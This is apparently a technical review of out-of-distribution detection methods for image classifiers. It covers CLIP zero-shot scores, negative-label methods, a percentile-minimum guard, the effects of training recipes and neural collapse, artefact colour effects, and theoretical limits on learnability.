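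On ImageNet, the mean is slightly misleading because OOD images match the thousand varied class names a little better on average than ID images do, so adding the mean to sharpness makes detection worse. On EuroSAT, sharpness is misleading because satellite images match none of their class names distinctly. MCM's AUROC there is 20.2%, which means it usually rates an ordinary photograph as more familiar than a satellite image. *COOkeD* also reports that zero-shot CLIP is much less accurate at classifying satellite and texture images.

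Ming and colleagues had already measured this reversal in 2022. Without the softmax, MCM is the maximum cosine. Removing the softmax raised average FPR95 on ImageNet from 42.74% to 69.08% but lowered it on a dataset of pet breeds from 1.70% to 0.14%. They described the pet results as similar and concluded that CLIP needs the softmax.

The number of class names also matters. When De la Jara and colleagues tested subsets of ImageNet's classes, maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the list grew. But a short list alone doesn't put maximum logit ahead. In the 2022 results, MCM still outperformed it by 0.33% to 2.22% with ten varied ImageNet classes, so the similarity of the classes probably matters too.

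### Negative labels from WordNet

NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, gives CLIP other words to compare the class names with. It takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, measures how close each is to the ID class names, and keeps the 10,000 most distant as negative labels. With $\tilde\ell_j$ as the image's similarity to negative label $j$, the score is the share of the softmax that goes to the ID names:

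$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_c e^{\ell_c/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\ell_c/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\tilde\ell_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.01$$

The full method computes this for 100 groups of negative labels and averages the results, which limits the damage from a few accidental matches.

Negative labels can recover the level that MCM loses. Suppose images A and B from the example both have a similarity of 0.25 to one negative label. A's similarity to its best ID name is 0.05 higher, which the temperature turns into odds of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, and a score of 0.99. B's similarity to its best ID name is also 0.25, so its score is 0.50. This may be why NegLabel does as well as maximum logit on the birds.

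The method depends on ID images matching the negative labels less often than OOD images do. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified score that counts matches. If each of $M$ labels independently matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with probability $p_2$, the expected counts are $Mp_1$ and $Mp_2$. With 10,000 labels, $p_1=0.010$ and $p_2=0.013$, an ID image gets about 100 matches and an OOD image about 130, with standard deviations of about 10 and 11. The difference between the expected counts grows in proportion to $M$, while the standard deviations grow in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. Adding labels therefore improves detection if $p_1$ is smaller than $p_2$, but worsens it if $p_1$ is larger.

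Real words are not independent, and only a limited number are useful as negative labels. On ImageNet, average FPR95 fell from 36.14% with 1,000 negative labels to 25.40% with 10,000, then rose to 31.67% with 50,000. With only the 100 most distant words it was 99.24%, far worse than the 45.00% for 100 random words, because the most distant words match neither ID nor OOD images.

The gain on ImageNet also varied between OOD datasets. NegLabel cut MCM's FPR95 from 32.20% to 1.91% on iNaturalist but only from 58.50% to 43.56% on Textures. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025) points out that the negative labels describe iNaturalist so well that they can identify an image's true label, while the scene datasets SUN and Places are closer in meaning to ImageNet. Some negative labels also match ID images. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) found that proper nouns and subcategories of the ID classes caused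 NegLabel to flag ID images as OOD.

In the audit, NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points better than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST. The selection step barely adapted to the task, since 89.5% to 93.0% of the words it chose were the same as for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that WordNet covers the differences between ImageNet and its OOD data well, but covers those for CIFAR-100 and MNIST poorly. Conjugated Semantic Pool, which also draws on WordNet, did much worse than MCM on MNIST too, though slightly better on CIFAR-100.

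Missing words are unlikely to be the whole problem, because the OOD images for MNIST include clothing, animals and vehicles, all of which WordNet can name. The weakness may come from the ID images. CLIP classified only 38% of the MNIST digits correctly, so an image of a digit may match the digit's name little better than it matches 10,000 other words. The audit does not distinguish between these explanations.

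Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that detection with ID and OOD phrases withstood common image noise but was highly sensitive to how the phrases were written. NegLabel works best with the template "the nice [class]". The audit kept that template for NegLabel and used "a photo of a [class]" for the other methods, so NegLabel and MCM differ in their templates as well as in the words inserted into them.

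*TINS* (2026) addresses the fixed vocabulary by learning new negative labels during use from images that already look unfamiliar. With sketches of ImageNet classes as the ID data, its average FPR95 was 2.03%, compared with 27.42% for NegLabel. However, its scores depend on earlier images, and 40 learning steps per image cut its speed on ImageNet from 263 images per second to 105.

### Taking the minimum of calibrated percentiles

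De la Jara and colleagues propose Complementary Evidence Guard, which keeps the score $B$ from an existing detector and adds two separate checks for each image, a level score $L$ and a sharpness score $S$. Both added scores also use local evidence. $L$ includes the ten patches with the highest relative confidence, and $S$ includes how much the strongest region stands out from the rest of the image.

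The guard then compares each score with its values on 1,000 unlabelled ID images and converts it to a percentile $U$. The final score is the lowest of the three:

$$G(x)=\min\{U_B(x),\,U_L(x),\,U_S(x)\}$$

An image at the 60th percentile on the original score, the 55th on sharpness and the 1st on level gets a score of 1, the lowest of the three. Their average would be about 39, which wouldn't show that the level is unusual.

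The main results are averages that weight ImageNet (two tasks), CIFAR (two tasks) and MNIST equally. FPR95 fell from 38.1% to 28.8% for GL-MCM and from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM. All nine detectors improved, and the gap between the best and worst of the five that use only class names shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3. Adding the guard to the Mahalanobis distance gave the lowest error, 21.7%.

Most of GL-MCM's gain came from CIFAR-100 (67.8% to 53.6%) and MNIST (31.2% to 14.0%). On ImageNet-1K, its FPR95 barely changed (53.1% to 52.7%) and its AUROC fell slightly. Without MNIST, the average improvement is 5.3 points for GL-MCM and 10.7 for MCM.

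Each additional check has a cost, because it will also reject some ID images. If the three percentiles were independent, each check could reject only about 1.7% of ID images if the system is to accept 95% overall. An uninformative check should therefore make detection worse, and the control experiments confirm it. These are the results of adding different checks to MCM:

| Added to MCM | Average FPR95 (%) |
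|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6 |
| Random noise | 54.1 |
| Entropy | 47.2 |
| Variance of the logits | 47.2 |
| Sharpness | 37.5 |
| Level | 32.0 |
| Level and sharpness | 30.5 |

Level helps most, as expected, because MCM discards it. But the theory of level and sharpness explains only part of the gain. Sharpness also helps, even though MCM already measures it over the whole image, which suggests that the patches add new information. Without the local evidence, the full guard reached only 35.8%.

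The minimum isn't essential either. Averaging the three percentiles gave 32.6%, and two standard rules for combining statistical tests, Simes and Fisher, gave 29.9% and 30.0%. De la Jara and colleagues kept the minimum so that a single unusual value would be enough to reject an image.

That strictness hurts detection when the original detector is already good and an added check is poor. On EuroSAT with CLIP, the guard raised the energy score's FPR95 from 16.8% to 24.1%. The sharpness check is a likely cause, since sharpness is misleading on satellite images.

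De la Jara and colleagues designed the guard on smaller samples of the same five tasks used for the headline results, so those results are also not an independent test. They acknowledge that the full-size run shows stability under more data, not success on new tasks. However, they fixed all the settings before examining OOD results for SigLIP2 and PE-Core. On these models, the guard lowered MCM's average FPR95 by 14.3 and 8.6 points, respectively, but worsened five of the ten individual task results. With maximum logit on SigLIP2, the guard raised the average FPR95 from 28.77% to 30.25%.

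A milder version of the guard gives the original percentile two thirds of the weight and the minimum one third. Across nine models, three detectors and five tasks, it lost at most 1.0 point, compared with 16.0 for the full guard, but it gained an average of 1.5 points, compared with 5.7. De la Jara and colleagues chose those weights after seeing where the full guard had failed.

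## How training and the classifier's task change what a detector can see

In the audit by De la Jara and colleagues, replacing CLIP with another model often changed which detector ranked first. Those models differ in several ways, so the audit can't show which difference mattered. Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training recipe, testing 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. Some recipes distort or blend the training images, some use adversarial images, and some are long modern recipes designed for accuracy.

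The eight OOD sets were the usual near-OOD and far-OOD sets for ImageNet, two sets of digits and clothing, and a collection of synthetic test images. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors' settings for these networks because the defaults suit ordinary training.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to detection

Earlier studies had found that more accurate classifiers detect OOD data better, but most compared different architectures and tested only a few scores. In this experiment, the average AUROC rose with accuracy only up to the standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.19% of ImageNet correctly. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The table shows some of the networks, with each AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets.

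| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.2 | 74.5 |
| Images redrawn in other styles | 60.2 | 84.7 |
| Moderate adversarial training | 70.5 | 86.0 |
| Same code, no adversarial changes | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| timm A2 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| timm A1h | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

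MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The timm and TorchVision recipes, named after software libraries, combine several techniques.

Accuracy itself doesn't seem to cause the decline. MixUp and AugMix give the same accuracy but differ by more than five points in AUROC, and the two timm recipes differ by 11. The rise at lower accuracies also mostly reflects adversarial training, which was used for most of the networks in that range. The network trained on restyled images is ten points less accurate than the one with moderate adversarial training, yet its AUROC is only about a point lower.

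For confidence scores, a small part of the rise occurs simply because a more accurate classifier gets fewer ID images wrong. Averaged over the networks, MSP's AUROC was 90.72% when computed with correctly classified ID images and 67.70% with misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by the share of ID images in each group. If both figures stayed fixed, 20 more points of accuracy would raise MSP's AUROC by about 4.6 points. The AUROC of GRAM, a score that compares how feature channels activate together at several layers, would barely change, because it was 89.67% with correctly classified images and 89.66% with the others.

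### Training changes the order of the detectors

Krumpl and colleagues divided the variance in AUROC among the training recipe, the detector, the category of OOD data and their interactions. An interaction between recipe and detector means that some detectors do better or worse on a network trained with a particular recipe than the detector's average and the recipe's average would predict. Only interactions that involve the detector can change how the detectors rank.

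| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) | Can it reorder detectors? |
|---|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2 | No |
| Recipe and detector together | 21.1 | Yes |
| Recipe | 9.7 | No |
| All three together | 8.7 | Yes |
| Detector | 7.1 | No, it sets the average order |
| Detector and OOD category together | 5.3 | Yes |
| Recipe and OOD category together | 3.4 | No |
| Remainder | 10.6 | Partly |

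The category of OOD data explains the largest share of the variance because near-OOD data are hard for almost every detector. But the category changes the order of the detectors much less than the training recipe does. Its interaction with the detector accounts for 5% of the variance, compared with 21% for the recipe's interaction, which rises to about a third when the near-OOD sets are removed. The three-way interaction accounts for 8.7%, but it matters less than it appears to, because it is only 1.16 times what the remaining variation would produce by itself.

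These shares of the variance describe this collection of networks. They could be quite different in a study with fewer extreme training recipes or more varied OOD data.

Detectors such as ReAct and SCALE suit ordinary training because they were built around the activations it produces. In a standard ResNet-50, the average activation is nearly constant across the features for ID images, but lower and more variable for OOD images. ReAct's cap on high activations takes advantage of that difference. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 shrink the features and concentrate them in fewer directions. With TorchVision 2, the share of near-zero activations is more than a hundred times higher than in the standard network. The pattern that ReAct relies on fades, as its FPR95 (%) on iNaturalist shows:

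| Recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

ReAct nearly halves the maximum logit's error in one setting but does worse than the maximum logit in another, even though the images and architecture are the same.

GRAM and fDBD vary less. fDBD measures how far the features $h$ lie from the boundaries between the predicted class $\hat y$ and each of the other $C-1$ classes, then divides by the distance from the mean training feature $\mu$:

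$$S_{\text{fDBD}}(x)=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq\hat y}\frac{|z_{\hat y}-z_k|}{\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_k\rVert\,\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

If the logits are roughly equal at the mean, doubling an input's distance from the mean in the same direction also doubles its distance from every boundary, so its fDBD score doesn't change. A training recipe that makes feature length uninformative therefore does little harm to fDBD. On average, AUROC was 2.2 points lower for fDBD and 1.7 points lower for GRAM on the other networks than on the standard one.

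SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21, and GRAM was second at 6.5. GRAM's rank varied less, so someone who has to choose a detector without testing it might prefer GRAM, even though it performs worse than the best alternatives on an ordinary ResNet-50.

Because the architecture and data are fixed, differences between these networks must come from training, but the experiment can't always isolate which part. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp, CutMix, softer labels and other changes, and each recipe is represented by only one network, so its effects can't be separated from chance differences between training runs. Feature shrinkage is a plausible cause of ReAct's failure, but so far the evidence is only a correlation, because Krumpl and colleagues measured it on just four of the networks and did not vary it separately. There was a similar divide in a small check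 on four vision transformers, where distance and statistical scores held up better than activation shaping.

### Neural collapse

Features can compress much further if a classifier keeps training after it fits nearly all its training images. They often approach a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020.

First, the features of each class shrink towards their class mean. Second, the class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. Write $m_c=\mu_c-\mu$ for the centred mean of class $c$, $R$ for its length and $\theta$ for the angle between any two of these vectors. With $C$ classes of equal size, the centred means add up to zero, so

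$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_c m_c\Big\rVert^2=CR^2+C(C-1)R^2\cos\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

Three classes end up 120 degrees apart. Ten classes are about 96 degrees apart, and a hundred are barely more than 90.

Third, the last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean, so $w_c=\alpha m_c$ for some constant $\alpha$. The fourth part follows from the others. For centred features $u=h-\mu$, the squared distance to a class mean is

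$$\lVert u-m_c\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+R^2-2\,m_c^\top u$$

Only the last term differs between classes, and it is proportional to the logit (ignoring biases). The class with the largest logit therefore has the nearest mean.

In a fully collapsed network, all training images of a class have the same features, so their cosine similarity to the class mean is exactly 1. All training images also share the same largest logit, $\alpha R^2$. An OOD input whose features lie halfway between two of ten class means has a cosine similarity of only 0.67 to each, so a score based on direction can detect it easily.

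A score based on the largest logit may miss an OOD input if its feature vector is long. Suppose the vector is three times as long as the closest class mean and has a cosine of 0.5 with it. The largest logit is then $0.5\times3=1.5$ times the ID value, so the input scores as more familiar than any training image.

The effect on the Mahalanobis distance is harder to predict. As the classes shrink, so does the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, which makes the distance more sensitive to small deviations from a class mean. (At complete collapse, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the score is undefined.) This helps if OOD inputs still deviate from the class means. But a network that compresses its training images may also compress unfamiliar ones onto the same few points, and then the distance couldn't separate them from ID inputs. We can't tell which will happen from the ID features alone.

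### Test sets grouped by CLIP similarity

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) uses neural collapse to explain why different detectors perform best on different networks. It compares about 20 detection scores on a VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned.

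Four distances between each OOD set and the ID data were computed from CLIP's image vectors. Two compare the sets as a whole, and two measure how close the images come to individual ID classes. A clustering algorithm then used these distances to sort the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups, which don't always match the usual labels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, SVHN is the most distant set by one of the overall measures, but it lies closer to individual classes than Places365 and Textures do, and it ended up in the mid group.

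They ranked the scores by how well a system would avoid errors as it accepted more inputs, counting every accepted OOD input as an error. On the VGG-13, energy and maximum logit were among the best scores for near data. For mid and far data, the best scores were more often fDBD, NNGuide and CTM. NNGuide multiplies energy by similarity to confidently classified training images, and CTM takes the highest cosine between the features and any class's weights. On the transformer, GradNorm and a kernel version of PCA reconstruction error were consistently competitive at all three distances. Simple confidence scores such as MSP were best at finding ordinary misclassifications on both networks.

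The table gives two measures of collapse. Spread is the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, so a lower value means more collapse. Alignment is the overall cosine between the class means and the classifier's weights, calculated from the reported distances between them. It is 1 at full collapse.

| ID data | Classes | Spread, VGG-13 | Alignment, VGG-13 | Spread, transformer | Alignment, transformer |
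|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0081 | 0.98 | 0.0120 | 0.37 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.0095 | 0.97 | 0.0152 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0079 | 0.94 | 0.0124 | 0.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.0021 | 0.98 | 0.0372 | 0.44 |

The VGG-13 is closest to collapse on Tiny ImageNet, where CTM does best, as expected of a score that compares directions. In the transformer, the weights are far from the class means, so closeness to either describes less fully how the network classifies.

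The most direct evidence that the task matters comes from comparing CIFAR-100 with SuperCIFAR-100, which uses the same photographs but replaces the 100 classes with 20 broader groups. On the same out-of-distribution images, energy, maximum logit and NNGuide did best for a VGG-13 trained on the 20 groups, and fDBD joined them when the network was trained on the 100 classes.

Neural collapse does not convincingly explain every result. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute CTM's weakness on CIFAR-100 partly to a lack of collapse within classes, but by their measure the classes there are slightly more compact than on CIFAR-10, so the poorer alignment between weights and means is a more plausible cause. They also found that projecting features onto their main principal components improved NNGuide on mid-distance data, although the projection hardly changed most measures of collapse. They suggest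 the improvement comes from how the projection moves the OOD features, which none of these measures describe.

They conclude that the learned feature space largely determines which detectors work. The results fit that conclusion, but comparing the two networks can't establish it, because the transformer differs from the VGG-13 in architecture and pre-training as well as in degree of collapse. Its pre-training may also have included some of the OOD categories. A stronger test would take one architecture and stop its training at different degrees of collapse.

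### Red ink and black ink

What a classifier learns to look for can also affect which unfamiliar objects a detector finds. Anthony and colleagues call this the invisible gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later research found that people notice unexpected objects more often when those objects resemble what they are watching.

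Anthony and colleagues tested 40 OOD detection methods on seven benchmarks. One benchmark used their skin-lesion classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on photographs without ink marks. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for photographs with red ink than for those with black ink, even though red ink looks more like the reddish lesions.

However, red and black marks might also differ in size or position. To check for this, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts in other skin photographs. They shifted each chart's average colour but kept its texture, turning reddish and yellow charts black and giving the others the average colour of a lesion.

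All 30 post-hoc methods had a higher AUROC on the lesion-coloured versions than on the black ones. This supports a real effect of colour, but the results of the individual methods complicate another of the study's findings. Feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points when the colour was unlike a lesion, compared with 1.5 for methods that use the classifier's output or second-to-last layer. Splitting those averages by type of artefact gives these losses, in points of AUROC:

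| Artefact | Feature-based methods | Confidence-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Colour charts | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Recoloured charts | 3.7 | 4.2 |

The two families differ only on the ink, which Anthony and colleagues did not recolour. On the charts, where they controlled for colour, both families lost about the same amount. So the large gap between red and black ink may be partly due to something besides colour.

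The effect can change which detector scores higher. On photographs of metal nuts marked with ink, KNN scored 71.0% and MSP 58.8% when the ink was similar in colour to the nut, but MSP led by 45.3% to 36.9% when the colour was different. These figures are rough because the test included only 16 inked nuts.

Anthony and colleagues tested how a classifier's training images affect which artefacts a detector can find. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. For networks trained on the original X-rays, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% as the squares went from bright to dark. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. For these networks, dark squares were easier to detect than bright ones, and AUROC fell by 4.28% as the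 squares went from dark to bright.

The reversal is the study's best evidence that the effect depends on what the network has learned, because it followed a change to the training images. It doesn't prove that resemblance to the heart explains the effect, because darkening every heart also changes the overall range of brightness in the training data. A control that darkened another region of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

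### Colour in the high-variance directions

To see where colour appears in the features, Anthony and colleagues computed the principal components of a layer's training features and measured how well each one separated artefacts with lesion-like colours from other artefacts. In an early layer of the skin classifier, components with more variance tended to separate the two groups better (rank correlation 0.47).

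The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training data vary widely. Skin photographs already vary in colour, so even a large change in colour may add little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues suggest that this is why the distance misses artefacts with very different colours.

They then selected the five components that best separated the colours and called the space they span the nuisance subspace. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, they removed them from the features:

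$$h_{\text{proj}}=(I-UU^\top)\,h$$

They found the directions using the colour charts and tested the result on ink. The gap between similar and dissimilar ink narrowed notably for the three methods they plotted, and it also narrowed for several other feature-based methods.

That result is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. If the distance missed black ink because it gave these directions too little weight, giving them no weight should not help. The gap could have narrowed because the directions had helped detect red ink more than black, or because they mostly added noise. A narrower gap also doesn't necessarily mean better detection, since it can come from a lower score on red ink.

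Random changes to colour during training were less reliable. Strong changes reduced KNN's gap between the two kinds of ink from about 15 points to 10 but widened the gap for CoP, another feature-based method, from 6 to 10. They also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

The effect depends on the layer as well as the network. With the Mahalanobis score, red ink was easier to detect than black ink at most layers of the ResNet-18, but the order reversed at some layers. The projection is also limited in practice because it needs examples of artefacts in different colours to find the nuisance directions. Charts were useful for dealing with ink in the same kind of photograph, but a hospital would still need to know that colour was the problem before it could remove it.

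## What no split of a classifier's features can recover

Most of the detectors described so far compute a score from what a classifier has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, argues that adjusting the score cannot make this approach reliable, because a classifier learns only what separates its training classes. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by the shape of the head. It measures the same shapes in a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane's nose resembles a dog's, the network may confidently label the aeroplane a dog, and the aeroplane's features may lie among those of real dogs.

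Logit scores measure how uncertain the network is about which ID label to choose, and distance scores measure how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the input came from another source. A photograph of a cat beside a dog is ID even though its label is uncertain, while the aeroplane is OOD but may have a confident label and ordinary features.

### An example with identical features

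In a simplified example, two numbers represent each image. The first, $x_1$, describes the head or nose and is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. The second, $x_2$, is 0 for animals and 1 for aeroplanes. A network that keeps only the feature $h=x_1$ classifies every cat and dog correctly.

| Image | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Feature $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | −1 | 0 | −1 | $s$ |
| Dog (ID) | +1 | 0 | +1 | $t$ |
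| Aeroplane A (OOD) | −1 | 1 | −1 | $s$ |
| Aeroplane B (OOD) | +1 | 1 | +1 | $t$ |

There are four pairs of an ID image and an OOD image. The cat ties with aeroplane A and the dog ties with aeroplane B, and each tie counts as one half. The other two pairs compare $s$ with $t$ and $t$ with $s$, so exactly one is in the right order, or both are ties. Either way,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1}{4}=50\%$$

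This holds for MSP, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and any combination of them, because they are all functions of $h$. Splitting $h$ into parts doesn't help either. More generally, if a share $q$ of the OOD inputs have features distributed exactly like ID features, no score computed from the features can have an AUROC above $1-q/2$. If one in ten OOD inputs is like this, the limit is 95%.

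Li and colleagues produced nearly the worst case with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. With dogs as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. Cats were the only animals in the training set, so the network could classify them without learning what distinguishes them from dogs.

The network in the example could also have kept $x_2$. The feature $h=x_1+c\,x_2$ takes the same values on the training images whatever $c$ is, because $x_2$ is 0 in all of them. With $c=5$, the aeroplanes have feature values of 4 and 6, far beyond those of the dogs. As in the first toy dataset of Tajwar and colleagues, a distance score then detects the aeroplanes perfectly and MSP gets every pair wrong. The classification loss has no effect on $c$. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, shrinks $c$ towards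 zero, and without it $c$ stays near its random starting value.

### How much of the error comes from the features

To estimate the overlap in ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, using labelled examples of both. Because an ordinary detector never sees the OOD examples, they treat the classifier's error on new images as irreducible. One of their OOD sets, ImageNet-OOD, takes images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection and excludes the thousand ID classes. On this set, the error was still above 5% for the largest model they tested, DINOv2's ViT-G/14, an image encoder trained without labels on a huge and varied collection of images.

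"Irreducible" is too strong, because this test allows only a linear boundary. If OOD features surrounded the ID features, a distance score could separate them even though a linear classifier would fail.

Much of the remaining error came from not knowing which directions to use. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose how many principal components to keep, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average over four networks. But on a small vision transformer, the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

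Uncertainty-based scores failed in both of the predicted ways. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label. With such photographs as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data, AUROC was only about 60%. The classifier was also about as confident on striped textures as on ordinary ID images.

A test on text gave a more extreme result. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on data like its training data. On sentence pairs taken from image captions, all four logit scores had an FPR95 of at least 95%, no better than random scores. This result is harder to interpret because the caption pairs have the same possible labels as the training data, so a detector meant to flag only new classes should accept them.

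### Hybrids, larger models and outlier exposure

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies. Adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Newer hybrids such as CORE do better on average, but they are still computed from the same features.

Larger models helped more. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's FPR95 was 80.4% for a ResNet-50 and 44.8% for the DINOv2 ViT-G/14. Some such gains may come from pretraining on the classes that count as OOD. In a comparison of 54 models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than the others but nearly the same accuracy.

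Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on new or corrupted pictures of the known classes. Adding an "other" class had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there.

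Their objection to epistemic uncertainty is less convincing, because it holds only for parameters that the ID data determine. They argue that with unlimited ID data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew, but they treated only the last layer as uncertain. In the cat-and-dog example, no amount of ID data gives any information about $c$, so a Bayesian model that included $c$ would stay uncertain about aeroplanes.

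### Generative models

A generative model estimates $p(x)$, the density of the ID data at the input $x$, so it does not depend on which features a classifier needs. But the best score for detecting a known kind of OOD data is the ratio $p(x)/p(x\mid\text{OOD})$, which $p(x)$ alone does not determine.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct ID density ranks points by their distance from 0, and its AUROC works out to 85.5%. A model with its mean far to the left fits the ID data very poorly, but it ranks points further to the right as more OOD and reaches 92.1%. That advantage depends on knowing where the OOD data lie. If the OOD mean were −2, the bad model's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the correct model's would stay at 85.5%.

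The same conflict appears in real features. One experiment started from the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. The model's fit to the ID data steadily worsened, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures, because it could often reconstruct textures accurately without having trained on them.

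### What the learnability theorems prove

Even a network that kept all the information in an image would face another limit, because it never sees OOD data in training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study algorithms that learn from ID samples and then face a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is OOD. If a decision rule $r$ has error rates $R_{\text{in}}$ on ID inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ on OOD inputs, its overall error is

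$$R_\alpha(r)=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(r)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(r)$$

Detection is learnable for a collection of ID-OOD pairs if, as the ID sample grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule at the same rate for every pair in the collection and every $\alpha$.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible for the collection of all pairs, unless every available rule divides the inputs into ID and OOD in the same way. The obstacle is overlap between the ID and OOD distributions. In the extreme case where the two are identical, the best rule accepts every input when $\alpha$ is below one half and flags every input when it is above. An algorithm that has only ID samples cannot determine whether $\alpha$ is above or below one half.

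Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if at least one available rule flags each input, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and the rules have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide in every possible way, and it is generally finite for networks of a fixed size. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC.

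Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection becomes learnable under certain restrictions. It is learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite, ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, and the network is large enough. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so this guarantee has little practical value. OOD detection is also learnable when there are finitely many possible ID distributions and one rule can come close to the lowest error on both ID and OOD inputs, or when densities are bounded and further conditions hold.

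Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any decision rule and add a weaker standard, under which the number of samples needed may depend on the ID distribution. The results disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues but are more encouraging overall:

| Assumption | Weaker standard | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
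| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ separates them | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD densities are smooth | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
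| No overlap, convex ID region, and the ID data have a density | Learnable | Not learnable |

The gap helps because no OOD input lies within $\tau$ of an ID input, so an algorithm can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training sample. As samples accumulate, the accepted region covers nearly all the ID data. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector. Without a gap, the algorithm has no basis for choosing how far to extend the region around each sample.

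The gap must exist in the representation the detector uses. In the cat-and-dog example, the aeroplanes are at least one unit from every animal when measured by $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the nearest-neighbour rule works with those features. It fails on $h$, where there is no gap. Near-OOD images may overlap with in-distribution images even in their original form, and Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether detection is feasible in that case.

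### Features often keep more than the task needs

One reply to Li and colleagues is that real networks rarely discard everything the classes don't require. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) states the opposite view most strongly. It proves that when a classifier is trained on a single domain, such as X-rays, an ideally compressed representation has zero mutual information with the features that identify the domain, because storing that information would add complexity without helping to predict the class.

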